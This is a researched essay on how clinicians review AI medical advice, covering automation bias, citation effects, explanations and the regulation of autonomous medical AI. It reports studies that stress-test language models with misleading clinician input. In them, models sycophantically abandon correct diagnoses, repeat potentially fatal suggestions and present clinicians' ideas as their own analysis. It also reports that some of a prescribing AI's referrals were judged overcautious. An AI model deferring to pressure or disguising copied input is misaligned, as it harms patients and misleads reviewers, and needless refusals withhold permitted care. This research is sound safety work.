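Doctors need time to work out why an AI system disagrees with them, and several trials fit the idea that they benefit less from good advice when they rush. The students in Roemer and colleagues' trial spent 505 seconds on each case with the model, compared with 287 without it, and did far better. Physicians in the GPT-4 treatment trial also took longer and improved. The doctors in ALLIANCE and the radiologists using commercial X-ray tools worked faster but were no more accurate.

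But the kidney specialists improved by 20 points without taking longer, and all these trials used different software. A better test compares the same people, using the same AI, with and without time pressure. Emely Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024). The experts abandoned about 7% of their correct judgements after bad AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. More time would probably help, but perhaps not much by itself.

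### Loss of skill

Deskilling can't explain why doctors did badly in trials that lasted about an hour, but it could make them worse reviewers in future.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The same group of experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

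A fall of six percentage points within a few months is alarming. Doctors coming to rely on the AI to spot adenomas is the most obvious explanation, but this wasn't a randomised trial. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after AI arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that more easily than a loss of skill.

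A hospital also cannot assume that the AI's benefits will make up for any lost skill. Heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a trial in which AI polyp detection gave experienced doctors little help, although the software worked well.

Trainees are a greater worry than experienced doctors because they may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found evidence of a similar risk outside medicine in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). School students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but then scored 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A hospital could similarly have trainees commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

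People who favor deferring to AI can cite deskilling as a reason to stop relying on clinicians' review, while those who want clinicians to keep authority can cite it as a reason to have doctors keep practicing the skill. Both arguments depend on how fast the skill fades and what it takes to maintain, which a short before-and-after study can't establish.

### The chess analogy

Chess is a popular analogy because people and computers have competed and cooperated at it for decades. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and afterwards promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to how skilfully they used their computers. Optimists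 took this as evidence that people and machines would do best together in other fields too.

The advantage didn't last, because chess programs became so strong that a player who overrules one in an ordinary game will nearly always make a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, almost every game at the top level is now a draw, so the human can add little.

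This history supports Emanuel and colleagues on one important point, that hybrid care could be best today and worse than AI alone in ten years. The analogy fits diagnosis from a complete written record quite well, because the doctor and the AI see the same information and there is a right answer.

It fits Dr Parker's decision much less well. In chess, the whole board is visible and the rules define winning, but her patient may have left something out, and there is no rule for how many bleeds are as bad as one clot. Chess programs also became so strong partly by playing millions of games against themselves, which harmed no one. If her patient recovers without anticoagulants, Dr Parker won't know whether PE-TER's advice would have led to a better or worse result.

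### Where review still pays

Review is most likely to help when the clinician is at least as good as the system, or makes different mistakes. PE-TER and Dr Parker perform about equally well, so it makes sense for her to check its recommendation. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that AI helped radiologists most when they were unsure and it was confident, while uncertain AI advice made them perform worse. A hospital could therefore hide the system's least certain advice.

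A clinician can also contribute without being able to overrule the AI. The analytica-world article *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a Max Planck study in which mixed groups of people and AI models diagnosed written cases most accurately, because people and AI tended to make different errors. Software combined the answers, so no single person or model had the final say. This would be hard to arrange for every patient, but it might suit difficult cases that can wait a day.

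AI models can also act as reviewers. Wu and colleagues had models check one another's plans and found that this could reduce errors, especially when the models came from different companies. It worked only if a strong model did the final review, and a badly chosen team could do worse than one model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found something very similar about people.

The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer looks for. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Checking only the recommendations on the screen won't reveal these, so a doctor has a better chance of catching them by first writing a short plan and then comparing it with the AI's.

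In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Answering first probably protects doctors from bad advice but makes them less likely to correct their own mistakes. If the system is much stronger than the doctor, showing its answer first may be better. If the two are about equal, or the system is new to the hospital, the doctor should probably answer first.

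AI can also be influenced by what it sees first. When clinicians answered first, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. Some of that agreement probably came from GPT-4 copying the clinicians' answers. A simple remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

How the AI presents its advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, answers with step-by-step reasoning improved doctors' accuracy on radiology cases, while ordinary answers and lists of possible diagnoses did not clearly improve it. However, Chanda and colleagues found that supporting citations made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

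Splitting the work between clinicians and AI may help more than any of these changes. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, people and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an encouraging medical example, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. This cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. But the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgement.

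## Whether clinicians can tell when the AI is wrong

A clinician who reviews an AI system's answers makes them more accurate overall only by correcting more errors than they introduce. This is hard when the system is accurate, because there are few errors to correct and the clinician has many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and the clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors and changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. The final accuracy is then *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the system is right 80% of the time, the clinician must be more than 4 times as likely to correct an error as to change a right answer to a wrong one. At 95% the ratio must be above 19, and at 99% above 99. If the hospital buys a more accurate system, a clinician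 whose *c* and *s* stay the same can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it.

### Forty-six physicians and CORA

Chanda and colleagues tested physicians' judgement in August 2026 using CORA, their retrieval system for dermatology questions. The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

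The study measured how well physicians handled disagreement with CORA. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Always deferring to CORA would have produced rates of 100% and 0%, so these physicians weren't deferring blindly.

The published counts are enough to reconstruct every combination:

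| Physician at first | CORA | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

CORA was therefore right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. This figure is calculated from the counts and should be checked against the paper's data, but it fits the paper's statement that physicians with CORA did no better than CORA itself. It also fits CORA's 86.4% accuracy on the larger pool of questions the researchers drew these from.

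CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians could improve on it only if they were more than seven times as likely to correct an error as to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong (34%), and wrong in 67 of the 644 that it got right (10%), which made them only about three times as likely. Their review therefore produced 36 fewer right answers than always accepting CORA's would have.

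Even if the physicians had kept all 48 of their right answers when CORA was wrong, they would have finished with 625 right decisions, 19 fewer than CORA. Rejecting good advice left them wrong in 61 decisions, while accepting bad advice did so in 17. Better judgement about which to believe could still have helped considerably, since someone who always chose correctly between the physicians' answers and CORA's would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%.

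### Resisting bad advice without recognising it

Physicians can score well on resisting bad advice just by rarely changing their answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment that used the same two measures, dermatologists kept their own right answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) when the AI was wrong. That is much better than the result with CORA, but the dermatologists mostly kept their wrong answers too. They adopted the AI's right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they had been wrong.

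Experience probably helps clinicians somewhat in recognizing the AI's errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainees in breast imaging. Advanced trainees had about a tenth of the beginners' odds of following a wrong estimate. When the AI was wrong, their median confidence in it was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the beginners. This was a simulation, and real errors may be less obvious.

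Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported a similar result for 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the physicians' expertise protected them. But before they saw the AI's prediction, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could barely have fallen even if they had followed every wrong prediction. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence for the researchers' view.

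Doctors also need a sense of how good the system is in general. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians rate the clinical reasoning of several language models. The ratings rose with the models' scores on standard medical tests, but the increases shrank as scores got higher. Physicians may therefore find it hard to tell a very good model from a slightly better one, and with models this good, they must judge more accurately when to override for their overrides to help.

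### When a citation seems to support the answer

Citations are supposed to help doctors check an AI system's answer, and CORA's were informative. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the raters thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

Physicians followed CORA's advice more often when they thought at least one citation supported it, even when the advice was wrong. Their adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 76.9%, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%. In 23 cases, a physician had the right answer but thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, and in 15 of those cases the physician switched to the wrong answer.

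All those citations pointed to real text in guidelines and a textbook, unlike the invented references that language models sometimes produce. But a real passage can cover the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. Suppose PE-TER cited a large, well-run trial in which full-dose anticoagulants prevented further clots in patients with pulmonary embolism. Dr Parker could look up the trial and confirm that result. But if the trial excluded people with kidney disease and a history of bleeding, it would provide little support for giving her patient the full dose. She would notice only if she read the list of exclusions, and a busy doctor who has already confirmed that the paper exists and is about the right treatment may well stop before reading it.

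CORA's display may have made this mistake easier to make. The software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, partly to save the physicians time, and hid the titles of the guidelines and textbook. Highlighting draws attention to what a passage says about the topic, which doesn't help if the problem is something the passage leaves out.

The counts don't support a rule that physicians should trust CORA only when they find its citations convincing. In cases where physicians found no supporting citation and only one of the two had the right answer, CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25, so always switching to CORA's answer would have been better than always keeping their own. A weak citation was a reason to look further, for instance in another guideline, but the study's instructions didn't allow that.

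These results have several limits:

- The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.
- The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have rated its citations generously and then switched for the same reason, despite instructions to judge the two separately.
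- The study covered one specialty and used multiple-choice questions, which list the right answer among the options.
- CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. Today's leading models would make fewer errors, but the errors that remain might be harder to spot.
- No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking twice.

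### When the clinician misleads the AI

Influence also runs from the doctor to the system, because doctors often tell a language model what they suspect before asking for its opinion.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with notes from an imaginary clinician. In the misleading version, the notes omitted the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest but that could delay the diagnosis or hurt the patient. The researchers told each model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

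With misleading notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop ranged from none for Gemini 3 Pro to almost 30 points for GPT-4o. The models also repeated some of the harmful steps, which clinicians had graded by how badly each could hurt the patient. Of the steps that could cause death, the average model repeated 32% at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-4o repeated 78%, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

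Good notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points. But those notes contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it.

Lopez and colleagues also had an imaginary clinician dispute each model's diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted every correction when its diagnosis was wrong, but when its diagnosis was right, it still switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted only about 27% of corrections. So a model that is harder to mislead may also be harder to correct. Hospitals now have newer models, and the results differed so much between models that a hospital would need to test its own.

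Zhu, Pan and colleagues found in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) that a newer model was still open to this kind of influence. They gave 308 exam-style cases to GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 and varied how the prompt described a physician who had chosen an answer. When Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed with the physician, it switched to the physician's answer 3.5% of the time if the physician was described as a medical student and 14.4% of the time if described as a specialist. It gave up 11.1% of its right answers when the prompt included a claim that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all nine previous cases, compared with 1.6% when the prompt included no history.

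GPT-4o had no way to check a physician's claim to be a specialist or to have a perfect record, though either would be a sensible reason to give that physician more weight. It also responded to cues that had nothing to do with the patient, and was more easily persuaded by a physician from the United States than by one from Cameroon, and by one at a prestigious academic centre than by one at a rural hospital.

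Reasons had a much larger effect than professional titles. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plausible argument for each wrong answer, then presented it as a physician's view. GPT-4o gave up 31.2% of its right answers after reading these arguments, compared with 1.2% when the physician gave no argument. When it read valid arguments, it corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o distinguished good arguments from bad ones well enough to be useful, but not well enough to reliably catch a confident doctor who gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

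### What agreement is worth

When a doctor and an AI system agree, their agreement is good evidence that they are right only if each would probably have disagreed if the other were wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the two agreed in 80 and were right in 94% of those. In the other 20, the system was right 15 times and the doctor 5 times.

Now suppose the doctor tells the system their diagnosis first, and it adopts the doctor's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. If it does so equally often whoever is right, it replaces 9 right answers with the doctor's wrong ones and 3 wrong answers with the doctor's right ones. The two then agree in 92 cases and are right in 78 of them, or 85%. That is only slightly better than the 80% the doctor achieved alone, so agreement is much less informative than before. Worse, the system endorses 9 of the 15 errors it would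 have caught. If it always copied the doctor, they would agree every time, and their agreement would give no evidence that the diagnosis was right.

A doctor can't easily tell when a model has copied the doctor's error. If the model says "you're right, I've changed my mind", the doctor at least knows that its answer has changed, but in Lopez and colleagues' study, the models presented the clinician's ideas as part of their own analysis. Such copying could also undermine Kempt and Nagel's rule that a disagreement should bring in a second physician, because a system that repeats the first physician's error produces no disagreement.

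Agreement with an AI can make doctors more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, and their confidence rose far more often than it fell. Some of the increase may have come from looking at the images a second time. Confidence gained from agreement is harmless if the AI reached its answer independently, but not if it was repeating the doctor's answer.

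### Whether explanations help

An AI's explanation helps a doctor see where it went wrong only when checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI only under that condition. A doctor can quickly check a claim that the patient's potassium is high, but checking a claim that the overall pattern favours lupus may take as much work as making the diagnosis.

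*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised trial with 101 radiologists, reports the strongest result in favour of explanations. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its ordinary answer. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors.

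The study's data on errors give that conclusion little support. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or the ordinary answer. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%), so radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. Among cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

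The trial shows that one format, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, is dangerous. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses, each with a short justification, followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors may stop considering other diagnoses because the list looks complete.

Other trials are less encouraging. Physicians in Xu and Hu's skin study gained 25.8 points when they saw only a prediction and a confidence level, but 17.7 when the prediction came with a written explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. The written explanations made their confidence match their accuracy better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which ones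 to follow.

Doctors react to visibly bad reasoning. In the 2026 paper *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians compared outputs from OpenAI's o3 model. In 50 cases they rejected its reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of those they also declined to rank its final answer first. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or argue persuasively for a wrong one, and the paper also found that physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones.

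### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score could help more than an explanation because it shows the doctor which answers to check. The score has to be calibrated to be useful, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A doctor who has good reason to be 80% sure could then reasonably override a system that reports 60%, but should hesitate to override one that reports 95%.

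Asking a language model how sure it is may not produce a score that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with physicians' titles, GPT-4o's average confidence was around 90 for both, and only about one to two points higher for right answers. A doctor could learn almost nothing from a gap that small. GPT-4o is old, but a hospital should still test its current model's confidence scores on questions with known answers before showing them to anyone.

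Comparing several models may give a better warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

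This is one of the more promising results because physicians got information about the particular case from a source other than the model they were checking. But the true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors a model makes by itself, particularly if all the models share a blind spot. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a doctor would see from a good system. If only one in 20 were wrong, many of the red lights could be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them.

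Showing uncertainty can also reassure clinicians when it is meant to make them more cautious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI system's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the software showed where it was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and they took about seven seconds less per scan. This could be because they focused on the uncertain areas, which would be good, or because the display simply reassured them.

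### Committing to an answer first

Hospitals could also require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the experiments that *AI Watchdog* reviews, making people commit to an answer first, or delaying the AI's, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

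In Xu and Hu's study, physicians' final accuracy was about the same whether they saw the AI's input before or after forming their own view, but the order affected how they used the AI. When a written explanation came first, the share of physicians who were right only on images that the AI also got right increased by 19 percentage points. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did better with AI than with conventional resources in either order.

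The physicians in the CORA study all recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, but this gave them only limited protection against its errors. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up 15 of 23 right answers.

Recording a view first can also make the AI less accurate if the doctor pastes that view into the system and it is wrong. Lopez and colleagues found that it partly helped to add a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in their own reasoning. Across three models, this recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers worked better for those. It cut the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated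 from 32% to 5%, but also discarded about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

Chanda and colleagues propose that software should show whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and should require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Showing what a source proves could help physicians avoid both accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. The check might prevent some of the 17 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one, but it would also make it harder to accept good advice, which they rejected 61 times. Requiring the same check when physicians keep their own answer would treat the two choices more evenly, but would take more of their time.

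## What regulators let an AI system decide alone

Most rules on medical AI rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes, although they do this rather unreliably. Even so, few regulators forbid autonomous AI. A company that wants its system to make a clinical decision alone may need permission to sell it, usually from the agency that regulates medical devices. It may also need an exception to the licensing laws for practising medicine.

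### The power to overrule in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

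Pozzi and colleagues cite the Act among the texts that call for humans to be able to overrule AI. But giving humans that power doesn't require them to review every case. Article 14 lets the safeguards vary with a system's risks, autonomy and setting, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A hospital might therefore comply by having someone monitor an autonomous system and switch it off if necessary. Europe already has at least one such system, Oxipit's ChestLink, which gained European certification in 2022. It reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds them normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

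Medical software is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the Act would cover PE-TER. Emergency triage systems are on a separate high-risk list. A general chatbot normally falls outside both categories, even when a doctor asks it about a patient, because both depend on what the developer intends the product for.

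None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which would include triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are at least a year later than before. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the EU can now also limit particular requirements where they overlap with other legislation, including medical device law.

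European data protection law already applies, and gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right is closer than Article 14 to a rule about individual patients, but it has exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

### Advice that needs no permission in the United States

In the United States, a system that only advises clinicians may not need permission at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, interprets a 2016 law that took some of this software out of the definition of a medical device. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), discuss the law's four conditions:

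1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients or caregivers generally counts as a device, according to CITI Program, a training provider.

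None of the four conditions concerns accuracy. A mediocre system can be exempt if it shows its reasons, while a much better one that can't show them needs the FDA's permission. The fourth condition also concerns what the developer intends, not whether busy doctors check. The physicians who used CORA could read its sources but still accepted some of its wrong answers.

Until January 2026, the FDA treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. Its commissioner presented them as a way to promote AI innovation, though the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

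PE-TER would still be a device if it read the CT scan itself. Even if it worked only from a radiologist's report, the new policy probably wouldn't cover it, because more than one treatment is reasonable for Dr Parker's patient. The FDA has also treated urgency as a reason to regulate software, since a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis for the software's advice.

### Who may prescribe and who may refuse care

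The FDA regulates products, and the states license the people who practise medicine. Federal law requires a prescription for a drug to come from a practitioner licensed to administer it. State laws allow physicians and, to varying degrees, other professionals such as nurse practitioners to prescribe. An AI system has no such licence, however accurate it is.

Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and that Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving rules for AI.

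Other laws reserve decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision. The law restricts refusals much more than approvals, which makes sense if the main worry is that insurers will use AI to deny care cheaply. It doesn't cover disagreements between a treating doctor and a hospital's system.

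Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. Therapists there can still use AI for administrative work, and can use a treatment plan it drafts if they review and approve it.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

The best-established autonomous use in the United States is a test for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months.

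The FDA authorised the software for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The agency told clinics not to use it for some higher-risk patients, including pregnant women, whose retinopathy can progress quickly. If the photographs aren't good enough, staff retake them or send the patient to a specialist. The software does not choose treatments.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites and reported the results in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018). The software detected 87% of the people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 91% of those without it, beating the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. If 200 in every 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them, who might then go untreated for a year. It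 would also send about 72 others to a specialist unnecessarily, but each would lose only an afternoon.

The trial compared the software with a specialist reading centre that used better images, so it didn't show whether the software was more accurate than an ordinary eye examination. A later trial suggests that the software's main benefit may be convenience, which matters because an imperfect test is much better than none for someone who would otherwise skip the examination. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (2024), Risa Wolf and colleagues studied 164 young people with diabetes. All of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed an examination.

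Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended. Clinics remain responsible for using it on the right patients and following up on referrals.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a treatment decision, whether to renew a prescription. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms of the office's best-known pilot. Doctronic, a telehealth company, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026.

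A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

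The list of permitted drugs includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, anticoagulants that doctors use to treat clots in the lung. The system couldn't have decided whether to start Dr Parker's patient on apixaban. If she had prescribed it, the system could in principle renew the prescription months later, though ideally a history of bleeding would make it pass the request to a physician.

The system must refer a request to a physician if the case is complex or the information conflicts, for example when the database shows a newer prescription at a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal to one.

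Utah planned to withdraw physicians gradually. Under the original agreement, they would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, check every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

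Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so physicians were approving every renewal. The pilot's published results come from a system with a clinician in the loop, although it is famous as an example of autonomous prescribing. The agreement's first term ran until October, and the office had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue after that.

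### What the Utah results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

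In every 100 requests, then, the AI would have renewed about six prescriptions that the first physician wasn't ready to approve. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This second review could only raise the approval rate, because it didn't recheck renewals that the first physician had approved, perhaps too easily. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They judged the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about something important.

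According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and an independent evaluation has begun. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently. It also points out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The required number of cases is small for judging rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be more than a 75% chance of seeing no such case in 250 renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

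In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot to be suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). State officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the officials have since set up a working group with the board.

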